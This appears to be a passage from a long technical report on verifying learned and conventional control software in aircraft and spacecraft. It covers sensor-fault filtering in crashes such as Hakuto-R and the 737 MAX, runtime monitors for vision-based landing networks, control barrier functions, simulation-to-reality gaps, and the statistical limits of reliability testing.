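Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lander from the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon in April 2023 after its software rejected a correct reading. As ispace (2023) explains, the measured altitude rose by about 3 km when the lander crossed the rim of a crater and the ground dropped away beneath it. Mehta identifies the crater as Atlas in *Moon Monday #129*. A software filter designed to protect the lander from a faulty altimeter classed the jump as a sensor fault, and the software ignored the altimeter from then on.

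The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s as planned, but its computed altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

If the filter had been the gate described above, with a standard deviation of 100 m, it would have applied its rule correctly. The mistake was in the predicted value, which did not account for the crater. ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and it says its simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. With a map of that terrain, the software could have predicted the 3 km jump and used the reading to confirm its position.

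A correct variance might also have helped. The variance of the altitude estimate should grow while the filter receives no altimeter readings. If the standard deviation grew by 10 m every second, it would exceed 1,000 m after about 100 seconds. A difference of 3,000 m would then be within three standard deviations, and the gate would accept altimeter readings again.

Readmitting data after a delay is not always right, however. Schiaparelli's software did so after five seconds, and the lander crashed. The designers of both landers had decided in advance that a disagreement would mean a faulty altimeter, but in both cases the altimeter was right and the computed state was wrong. Software cannot tell which of two conflicting quantities is wrong by comparing them, so it needs a third source, such as a second altimeter of a different type or a terrain map. ispace's next lander probably crashed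 too, in June 2025, and the company found problems with the lander's speed and an altitude sensor, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*.

### False angle-of-attack data in airliners

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which air meets the wing. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, so some airliners have software that pushes the nose down. This software has no learned component, but it can be dangerous when the measured angle is wrong.

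*In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes what happened to Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, on 7 October 2008. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send false spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal quotes the ATSB's finding that it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

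The other two units worked correctly throughout, so the computers had enough information to reject the spikes. For example, if three units read 2, 2 and 50 degrees, the average is 18 but the median is 2. The A330's software did compare the three units, and when it detected a spike, it kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. However, a second spike at the end of that period could get through. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the finding that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Investigators considered cosmic radiation but never established what caused the unit's fault. The ATSB confirms that Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it.

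The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. False readings activated it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, so comparing them would have exposed the fault.

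Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. That is enough for a function that can safely switch itself off, as MCAS could, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A function that has to keep working needs at least three sensors, so that the system can reject a bad reading that differs from two good ones.

MCAS's *authority*, the amount of control it had, also mattered because it was limited for each activation but not in total. One activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could activate again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. If they reversed 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would move one degree further nose-down with every cycle. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, disables MCAS if they disagree substantially, allows one activation for each high-angle event and lets the pilots overcome it with the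 control column. But such limits also restrict the function in a real emergency.

### No equation for a runway

Software can check an altitude's unit and sign, and whether the altitude changes faster than is physically possible. A camera image is harder to check because no equation defines which pixels show a runway. Without that definition, an engineer can require a network to "find the corners of the runway in every image that contains one" but cannot write the requirement as a formula, so developers train the network on examples.

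The same gap limits formal verification, because a network can be proven locally robust even when its answer is wrong. Testing has a related problem, because it only measures the network's performance on images that people have already labelled.

Engineers can describe the physical scene more precisely than they can describe the image. Surveyors have measured the positions of the runway's corners, the camera follows the laws of perspective, and an aircraft cannot jump sideways. These facts rule out many wrong estimates, though they are not enough to identify which pixels show the runway.

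### Checking the runway's shape

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use the known shape of a runway to check a network that locates its four corners. Their method adapts a test that satellite navigation receivers use to find a faulty satellite signal. It has four steps:

1. The network estimates the horizontal and vertical position of each corner in the image, with a standard deviation for each estimate.
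2. Software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
3. From that position and orientation, it calculates where the real corners should appear in the image.
4. It divides each remaining difference by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the total is too large, it rejects the whole set.

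Four corners give eight coordinates, two more than the six numbers needed to describe the aircraft's position and orientation, and this surplus makes the check possible. If the errors are normal and the predicted standard deviations are right, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds t is e^(−t/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore rejects 1% of good images. At 30 images per second, it would cause about 18 false alarms a minute, so a practical system would need a higher threshold or a rule that tolerates isolated failures.

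The network learns its standard deviations from its own errors during training. For an error e and a predicted standard deviation σ, the usual loss is

½(e/σ)² + ln σ.

For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 when σ = 1, about 1.2 when σ = 2 and about 1.5 when σ = 4. The loss therefore penalises both too much and too little confidence, and training pushes σ towards the typical error for similar images.

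Valentin and colleagues trained three versions on 10,093 images from a public collection of landing approaches and tested them on 1,261 others. The images varied in runway, distance, approach angle and lighting. The mean error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 for the same networks with a conventional output layer. All versions ran at 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop.

The predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest raising them by about 20%. The check squares the errors, so if the real standard deviations are 20% larger than predicted, a threshold meant to reject 1% of good images rejects about 4%. If the predictions are too large, more faults pass the check.

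The researchers tested the check by simulating a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The totals for these faulty cases were clearly separate from those for normal cases. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one large, artificial fault. Valentin and colleagues also say the system still needs validation on real-world images.

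A more basic limit is that the check cannot detect errors that look like a change in the aircraft's position or orientation. Small errors in the eight corner coordinates can combine in eight independent ways, and six of those look exactly like such a change. If the network shifts all four corners together, the software finds an aircraft position that fits them and reports no problem. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect a fault when the errors are perfectly correlated. It would also miss the error if the network detected a parallel runway of the same size, because the corners would fit perfectly while the computed position was off by the distance between the runways.

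Inertial sensors can detect some of these errors. Suppose they show that the aircraft has moved 1 m sideways in the past second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, while the camera's estimates, with a standard deviation of 2 m, show a move of 30 m. The ratio in the gate is 29²/(0.25 + 4), or about 198, so the filter rejects the new estimate. But an error that grows by half a metre per second passes the gate every time, and the filter's estimate follows it. After a minute, the aircraft could be 30 m off. A system that identifies the wrong runway from the start also produces no jump, so only an independent position source such as satellite navigation would reveal the mistake.

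### Rules for following a centre line

NASA researchers studied a network that guides an unmanned aircraft along a runway on the ground, a task similar to that of the runway system of Paul and colleagues. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the distance from the centre line and the heading error, and a simple conventional controller steers. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu tested the complete loop in the flight simulator X-Plane. Each run takes about three minutes, so testing every combination of conditions would take far too long. Instead, a statistical program chose the conditions for each run, concentrating on those near the boundary between success and failure.

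The researchers usually counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centre line. About half the runs from varied starting positions succeeded, and those that started left of the centre line did much better than those that started on the right. The time of day mattered even more, with satisfactory performance only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The network had trained only on images from 9 a.m., and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow lay across the view.

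*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a later paper by He and Schumann, turns such findings into rules for a run-time monitor. The table lists some of these rules.

| Rule in He and Schumann | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Both estimates stay within fixed limits | Impossible positions or headings |
| The estimates do not jump | Motion that the aircraft cannot make |
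| The estimates do not stay constant for long | A frozen image or a failed network |
| Near the right edge, the aircraft does not keep pointing right for long, and the same on the left | An aircraft about to leave the runway |
| Local time is between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. | Lighting unlike the training images |
| Image brightness and blur stay within limits | Darkness, glare or fog |
| Nothing blocks a sensitive part of the image for long | Dirt or an insect on the lens |

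Most rules allow brief violations, since an isolated wrong estimate has little effect on a slowly rolling aircraft and constant alarms would make the system useless. If a violation lasts longer, the monitor can switch to another network or to a trusted fallback, which might stop the aircraft and call a remote operator.

The rule about dirt shows why the analysis was useful. He and Schumann covered different parts of the image with a black square and recorded how well the aircraft stayed on course. The square made little difference in most places, but it could cause failure near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The monitor can therefore ignore dirt outside these regions. They also found that a second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when dirt covers a critical region.

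How well such rules work depends on their thresholds. He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 p.m., yet their rule allows the system to run until 2:30. The time limit is also only a proxy for the real problem, which is the shadow. Its position depends on the season and the runway's direction as well as the hour. The papers show where the networks fail in simulation, but they do not measure how many failures the finished monitor catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

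### Confident mistakes and shared errors

A small predicted standard deviation is not enough reason to trust the network, because the same network learned to produce that number from the same images. If those images never included an aircraft's shadow, training did not teach the network to predict a large error for one. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network may be highly confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data, so they added the check on the runway's shape. Conformal error bounds have a similar weakness, because they assume that new images resemble the old ones.

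Some systems therefore test whether an image is unfamiliar. One approach records the network's internal values for all the training images and measures how far a new image's values lie from them, much as the gate measures the distance between a reading and its prediction. This test does not establish whether the estimate is correct. An unusual cloud may trigger it without affecting the corners, and the network may mistake a parallel runway for the intended one without triggering it, because the parallel runway looks familiar. The test can also miss differences between images that do not change the network's internal values.

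Any check that uses the same inputs as the network may repeat its errors. For example, a second network may make the same mistake if its images come through the same dirty lens. The shape check is more independent because it uses surveyed positions, but it still relies on the network to locate the corners. Satellite navigation, inertial sensors and radio altimeters fail for different reasons than a camera does, so agreement with them is better evidence. These sensors also need checking. He and Schumann's monitor uses a navigation signal such as GPS without treating it as verified.

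Like any trigger for a backup manoeuvre, the check must also act in time. It must reject a bad estimate while a landing aircraft still has enough height to climb away without relying on the camera.

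## When the real vehicle differs from the model

A monitor can receive an accurate height and sink rate, apply a rule that engineers have proved correct, and still act too late because the physics model behind the proof is wrong. If the aircraft sinking at 50 m/s can decelerate at only 7.85 m/s², 20% less than the model assumes, it needs 159 m to stop its descent instead of 127 m. A half-second delay raises that to 184 m. If the monitor still acts at 127 m, the aircraft hits the ground at about 22 m/s, or about 30 m/s with the delay.

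The proof fails at one step, which requires the spare height, h − v²/(2a), to stay constant during a full pull-up. The height h falls at the sink rate, v, while v²/(2a) falls at v times the real deceleration divided by a. The spare height therefore stays constant only if the real deceleration equals a. If the real deceleration is 20% lower, the spare height shrinks at a fifth of the sink rate, and the aircraft has lost 32 m of it by the time it levels off.

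Planning for the worst case means pulling up at 184 m, only 18 m below the height at which the recovery would count as a nuisance under the Auto GCAS rule. This leaves little room for any other error.

### Guaranteeing a slightly larger set

Engineers often cannot eliminate a disturbance, such as a gust, but can put a bound on it. *Input-to-state safety* is a guarantee that the vehicle stays inside an enlarged version of the safe set, where the enlargement depends on that bound. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) develops the idea for safety filters. In the notation of *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the enlarged set is

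S_d = { x : h(x) + γ(‖d‖∞) ≥ 0 }.

Here h is the barrier function, d is a disturbance added to the command, and ‖d‖∞ is the largest size d ever reaches. γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the size of the disturbance, so the guaranteed set shrinks back to the original safe set as the disturbance vanishes. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) requires this property.

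Suppose a filter keeps a drone above a floor. If h is the height above the floor in metres, the filter limits the commanded sink rate to 0.5h metres per second. A downdraught can add up to 2 m/s, so

dh/dt ≥ −0.5h − 2.

At 4 m below the floor the right-hand side is zero, so the drone cannot sink further, and γ(2) is 4 m. The engineer can set the floor 4 m higher in the software, or have the filter add a constant climb of 1 m/s to its limit, which halves the possible violation to 2 m. With the added climb, however, the filter keeps the drone at least 2 m above the floor in still air, even though it could safely go lower.

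This guarantee has two conditions. The first is that the real disturbance stays within the assumed bound. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) notes that safety may be lost if a disturbance is too large for its safety condition. In the drone example, a 5 m/s downdraught would push the drone up to 10 m below the floor.

The vehicle also needs enough control power to correct a deviation. At 4 m below the floor, the drone's filter commands a climb of 2 m/s. The descending aircraft has no such reserve, because a full pull-up already uses all its control power. Its filter cannot compensate for a weak pull-up by pulling harder, so the engineer has to compute the safe set using the weaker deceleration.

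### From a simple model to the full vehicle

The drone example assumes that the drone immediately climbs or sinks at the commanded rate. A real drone takes time to respond because of its motors, inertia and low-level controller. Engineers can sometimes carry the guarantee over to the full vehicle without modelling all of this.

Ignore the downdraught, and let e be the difference between the commanded and actual vertical speeds. Suppose tests show that the low-level controller shrinks the size of e at least as fast as e₀ exp(−λt). The filter's condition then becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh − |e|. Now define a more cautious barrier function,

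H = h − |e|/(λ − α).

Differentiating H gives dH/dt ≥ −αH, the ordinary barrier condition, so H never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. Since h is never smaller than H, the drone stays above the floor. With α = 0.5, λ = 2.5 and an initial error of 3 m/s, the drone has to start at least 1.5 m above the floor.

The method works only if λ is larger than α, meaning that the low-level controller responds faster than the filter lets the drone approach the floor. The error must also keep shrinking while the command changes, which may not happen when a motor reaches its limit. On the X-62A, the load factor overshot because the actuators did not follow the simple lag in the model.

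### Learning the missing forces

Planning for the worst case is wasteful if the real vehicle is usually close to the model. An engineer can instead keep the physics model and train a component to predict the difference between the model's output and the measured motion. Suppose flight data show that the descending aircraft can decelerate at 9.2 m/s², give or take 0.3. Planning for 8.9 m/s² requires 140 m instead of 159 m, but the shorter distance is safe only if the 0.3 m/s² error bound is correct.

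A *Gaussian process* is a statistical method that provides such a range. From a set of measurements, it computes a predicted value μ(x) for any input x, and a standard deviation σ(x) that is small near the measurements and grows away from them. Under certain conditions, the true function f satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

for every x in a stated range, with a chosen probability such as 99%. The measurement noise has to be random, with a limited spread, and f has to be as smooth as the engineer assumed. The constant β depends on a limit on how complicated f can be, and the data cannot prove that limit.

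The computed uncertainty depends heavily on how smoothly the engineer assumes the error varies. Suppose the error in the modelled deceleration varies with airspeed and is typically about 2 m/s², and the engineer has a single accurate measurement at 50 m/s. If the engineer assumes that the error changes over a scale of 20 m/s, a standard formula gives a standard deviation of 0.9 m/s² at 60 m/s. If the true scale is 5 m/s, the standard deviation should be 2.0 m/s², so the computed range is less than half as wide as it should be.

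Neural-Fly, a method for drones in strong wind, first trains a neural network on flights in several winds to learn a set of force patterns φ(x). In later flights, the software estimates the missing force as φ(x)a and adjusts only the weights a, which it can do quickly because there are few of them. The theory bounds the remaining tracking error, but the bound grows with sensor noise, with how fast the wind changes, and with any part of the force that the patterns cannot represent. A damaged propeller may produce such a force. Because the weights keep changing in service, a proof that assumes fixed coefficients does not cover them.

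### Training on varied simulations

Another approach is to train the controller to tolerate model errors. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator changes its physical parameters from one practice run to the next. If every simulated aircraft decelerated at 9.81 m/s², a controller could learn to pull up at 127 m. If the deceleration varies between 7.85 and 9.81 m/s² and crashes carry a heavy penalty, pulling up earlier scores better. However, training usually maximises an average score, so the controller may still crash in a few runs at the edge of the range.

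Training with variation also reduces precision. *PINGU* (2026) tests learned controllers on a platform that floats on air to imitate a spacecraft. In one navigation task, a network trained without variation had a position error of 2.2 mm in simulation. With variation, the error was 27 mm in simulation and 58 mm on the hardware. *PINGU* describes the loss of accuracy in simulation as marginal, although the error grew twelvefold in this task, and credits variation with making the transfer to hardware possible.

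A wide range can also cover unplanned changes. InnoCube's engineers had meant to cancel the satellite's own magnetism with two sets of coils, but they used only one set for safety reasons. Djebko and colleagues had trained the network with cancellation errors of up to 25%, which covered this case.

Variation helps less when all the simulations share the same mistake. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the most reward, even if it works only because of an error in the simulator. For example, if the simulator omits stalls, the best-scoring pull-up may be so steep that a real wing would stop producing lift. Further tests in the same simulator would not reveal the mistake. A second simulator, written separately, is more likely to expose it. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (2025) describes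 training a controller for the Astrobee robot in one simulator, then testing it in another, on a ground rig and finally aboard the station, with retraining if a test went badly.

The simulator also determines when a practice run ends. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), each simulated run ended once the small aircraft had reached its target, so training never covered what to do afterwards. Real flights continued after the aircraft passed a virtual target, and in three of six attempts it manoeuvred aggressively to bring the target back into view.

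### InnoCube's learned controller in orbit

The InnoCube network is small, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The satellite's processor runs it in 38 milliseconds, well within the one-second control cycle. On 30 October 2025, the network turned the satellite to within one degree of the target on all three axes in 114 seconds.

This first version had trained with wheel speeds of up to 16,400 revolutions per minute (rpm). Before the test, the operators lowered the limit to 1,000 rpm or less, and soon afterwards raised it to 1,500 rpm on two axes and 700 on the third. They also limited the satellite's rotation to 20 degrees per second. The software clipped the commands to these limits, and the network still worked. Djebko and colleagues then trained it for another billion simulated steps with the new limits, and tested the result in December alongside the satellite's conventional controller.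 The table shows how many turns settled within one degree and how long those turns took.

| Turns in Djebko and colleagues | Learned controller, simulated | Learned controller, in orbit | Conventional controller, in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, six of them identical | 7 of 7, in 14–38 s | 7 of 7, in 44–96 s | 3 of 7, in 66–74 s |
| Six different turns | 6 of 6, in 26–96 s | 6 of 6, in 52–124 s | 2 of 6, in 78–134 s |

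The six identical turns took an average of 69 seconds in orbit and 37 in simulation. The main difference was in the reaction wheels. Each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after switching on, and wheels sometimes failed to respond near zero speed. The training simulator included neither fault. Djebko and colleagues chose not to add them because they wanted to find out whether the network could handle faults it had not been trained on.

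The learned controller did cope, and its final accuracy was similar to its accuracy in simulation. But drifting for 20 seconds only delays a satellite, while the descending aircraft would fall 1,000 m in that time. The comparison with the conventional controller is also weak evidence that learned control is better, because nobody had tuned the conventional controller after launch and its strictest original requirement was an accuracy of 17 degrees.

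The reported errors were measured against the satellite's own estimate of its orientation, which it computed by adding up gyroscope readings. A leftover gyroscope error of 0.02 degrees per second would turn the satellite 2 degrees off target in 100 seconds without appearing in the results. The Safety Cage never had to intervene, so the flights did not test whether it would catch a real failure in time.

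### Spacecraft tests reported in 2026

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has also flown a neural network that controlled where a satellite pointed. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) reports that this was the first time AI had directly controlled an essential function of a spacecraft, though Djebko and colleagues make a similar claim for InnoCube. The AFRL satellite carried a "watchdog" that looked for unfamiliar situations and a monitor that checked safety limits. Both ran in *shadow mode*, meaning they recorded what they would have done but could not take control. This is an easy way to count false alarms in real conditions, but it doesn't test the handover to a backup controller.

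Agreement between simulation and flight can also depend on information that was not available beforehand. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) compares ground tests with the orbital flight of a network that had to point a sensor at a target while keeping it away from the Sun. The results matched closely, but the researchers had rerun the ground tests after the flight using the satellite's actual starting conditions, which they say nobody could have known precisely enough days or weeks ahead. The match is good evidence that the model of the satellite was accurate, but it does not show that the team could have predicted that flight.

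### Learned agents on the X-62A

The largest aircraft in these tests is the X-62A. The US defence research agency DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop AI for close-range air combat. In August 2020, a learned agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, agents flew the X-62A against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board who could take over. AFRL counts 12 test flights that month, including some by agents from its own programme for longer-range combat.

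DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems. It mentions "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but does not describe them. The programme had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more.

In 2023 the agents progressed to dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, which is very little time for a safety pilot to react. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

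That is a good record, but it covers only 21 flights, during which the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Because the software changed between the first flight and the last, the flights do not count as 21 tests of a single system.

The early agents worked with simulated target data. In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to find a real T-38 jet and intercept it 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Using a real sensor removes one difference between test and reality, because its noise, delays and gaps are hard to simulate. The company calls the intercepts successful but does not give the number of failed attempts. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, in a parallel campaign, the Test Pilot School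 tried improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within set limits.

### Sampling and delay

A physics model can be accurate but supply data at a different rate from the real vehicle. The network in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* trained on 40 to 50 readings a second, but earlier flights had supplied only 10 to 20.

Such a mismatch can distort what a network infers. Suppose a network trained on 50 readings a second has learned to estimate speed from the difference between successive positions. At that rate, an object moving at 10 m/s shifts by 0.2 m between readings. At 10 readings a second it shifts by 1 m, so the network would estimate its speed as 50 m/s. If the software fills the gaps by repeating each reading, the object seems to stand still and then jump.

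Delay adds distance to a margin, but it can also make a controller unstable. Consider a controller that reduces a sideways error x at a rate proportional to the error, using readings that are τ seconds old:

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ).

Without delay, the error always dies away, but a delay makes the controller keep correcting an error that has already gone. The controller begins to overshoot once the product of its gain k and the delay τ exceeds about 0.37, and the swings grow without limit once kτ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. For k = 2 per second, these thresholds correspond to delays of 0.18 and 0.79 seconds. A controller that works in a simulator without delay may therefore oscillate on the real vehicle, even with a perfect model of the airframe. Engineers can include the delay in training or choose a smaller k, which makes the controller slower.

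### Corrupted memory and the A320 recall

Proofs and simulations also assume that the computer's memory keeps its contents. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 operating as JetBlue Flight 1230 pitched down without a command. EASA called the movement "limited", and the autopilot stayed engaged throughout (FLYER, 2025). On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls".

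The fault affected the elevator aileron computer, which helps move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, calls it a *single event upset* in a working paper, meaning that a particle of radiation changes data in a chip. EASA says a software update had made the computer susceptible to radiation, which was an existing hazard. The worst possible outcome, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive*, was an elevator movement large enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

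Airbus asked for updates to about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). EASA ordered airlines to modify or replace the affected units before the first flight on 30 November. It has since replaced that emergency order with one that allows other fixes. Airbus's wording identifies a weakness but does not prove that radiation caused the JetBlue event.

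The computer runs conventional software, but the same thing could happen to a neural network. InnoCube's network file is 105 kB, or about 840,000 bits. If a coefficient of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit number, changing its last bit alters it by 0.00000006, no worse than a rounding error. Changing the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Engineers can use memory that corrects single-bit errors, regularly compare the coefficients with a protected copy, and run a second computer to check the first. A clamp on the output limits the damage from a single command, but the network may keep sending the largest command allowed.

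### Signs in flight data that the model is wrong

Software can compare each measurement with the model's prediction, as ModelPlex's model monitor does, but noise makes a small, persistent error hard to detect from single readings. If the average error shifts by one standard deviation, a gate set at three standard deviations still accepts about 98% of readings.

A *cumulative sum* detects the shift by adding up the evidence. If r is the latest error in standard deviations, the software updates a total S with each reading:

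S_new = max(0, S + r − 0.5).

While the model is right, r averages zero and S keeps falling back towards zero. If that average shifts by one standard deviation, S grows by about 0.5 per reading and passes an alarm level of 5 after roughly ten readings. At that level, random noise causes a false alarm about once in 930 readings, or about every 15 minutes at one reading per second. A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but delays the warning. A second total, with the sign of r reversed, detects errors in the other direction.

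An alarm does not identify which assumption failed. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) notes that comparing the InnoCube satellite's commands, wheel speeds and orientation distinguished a wheel that responded late from a false speed reading. In one test, the measured speed of a wheel jumped by about 185 rpm. Given the masses and dimensions involved, a real jump of that size would have set the satellite turning at about 6 degrees per second. Its orientation did not change, so the speed reading was wrong.

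This kind of diagnosis requires the right records. The interceptor team suspected that a poor estimate of the target's position had affected some of its flights, but could not confirm this because the software had not logged the estimate.

Flight data also test only the parts of the model that the flight exercises. A steady descent provides no evidence about how hard the aircraft can pull up, so a monitor may not detect the weak deceleration until the aircraft is already in a recovery that depends on pulling up hard. A two-second full pull-up at a safe height would reveal the problem earlier, because the sink rate would fall by 15.7 m/s instead of 19.6 m/s. However, that test would be uncomfortable for airline passengers, and it would not show the effect of ice that forms afterwards.

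## How much evidence testing can give

A successful test flight is evidence that a system rarely fails, but the number of failure-free hours limits how low a failure rate testers can claim, whether or not the system contains a neural network. For the most serious failures, demonstrating the rate that aviation demands would take far more hours than any test programme can provide, so most of the confidence has to come from other evidence.

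### Three divided by the failure rate

If a system fails at a constant average rate of p per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). When t = 3/p, that chance is e⁻³, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3/p hours can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing. The 0.18% figure for Auto GCAS came from the same rule, with 1,670 activations in place of hours.

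Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours. To show that a system meets it, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They start with no opinion about the failure rate and update their estimate as test hours accumulate. After t failure-free hours, there is an even chance that the system will fail within the next t hours. After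 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a failure during the next ten-hour flight is still about 1%.

They also argue that the target of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years, and each aircraft may have many critical systems.

Failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend for a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini would want a long failure-free run after each repair. Retraining a network can introduce new faults too, so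 it would call for the same kind of run.

Testing can give more evidence about systems that rarely have to act. A flight control computer processes ten or more inputs a second, and a failure on any of them counts. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to the same mission target would take 16 days if a system received only one input a month and testers could try each input in a tenth of a second. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

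### Past experience and simple design

Engineers may have evidence that this arithmetic leaves out, such as many past successes with the same development method. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much this helps. If a method has met its target in all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes the chance is 11/12, so the next product still has about an 8% chance of missing its target. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when a neural network replaces conventional software.

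Expert judgement has a similar weakness. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that confidence in dependability claims should be treated formally. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the probability of failure on a flight is below one in a billion. If the expert knows nothing about how the system behaves when that claim is wrong, it might then fail on every flight. The probability that the next flight fails could therefore be as high as 1%, almost entirely because of the expert's doubt.

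Another reply is that knowledge of a design can replace some of the testing. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler say this works only if engineers design the system with validation in mind, keeping the number of interacting components small enough for formal proof and reliability analysis to be practical. This approach suits the short rules behind Auto GCAS and the descending aircraft's pull-up, but not a large network.

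However, a proof does not directly provide a failure rate. It depends on assumptions and may also contain an error. Littlewood and Strigini point out that finding such an error would not reveal whether the true failure rate was high or low.

### A network behind a monitor

Changing the architecture helps more, because it replaces an impossible test with two manageable ones. Suppose a network fails once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses one network failure in 100,000. If the failures are independent, the rate of undetected failures is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. Supporting the two figures would take about 30,000 failure-free hours for the network and 300,000 simulated network failures, all caught by the monitor.

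Now suppose that one network failure in a hundred has a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as dirt on a lens they share. The rate rises to 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times higher. In general it is

network failure rate × (c + (1 − c)m),

where c is the share of network failures that also defeat the monitor through a common cause, and m is the share of the others that it misses. When c is 1%, a monitor with a tenth of the ordinary misses makes almost no difference.

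Engineers could try to measure c by waiting for real network failures and counting how many get past the monitor. To show that this share is below one in 100,000, they would need to see the monitor catch about 300,000 failures without missing any. At one failure every 10,000 hours, that would take three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system. Injecting artificial failures is much faster, but these may not have the causes that real network failures share with monitor failures.

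Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written to the same specification, on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when separate teams make no common mistake, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

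For example, suppose 1% of images are dark, and each of two networks fails on 10% of the dark images and on none of the others. Each fails on 0.1% of all images, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one image in a million. But if their failures are independent only among the dark images, both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of those. That is one in 10,000 of all images, a hundred times as many.

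### From missed images to missed signs

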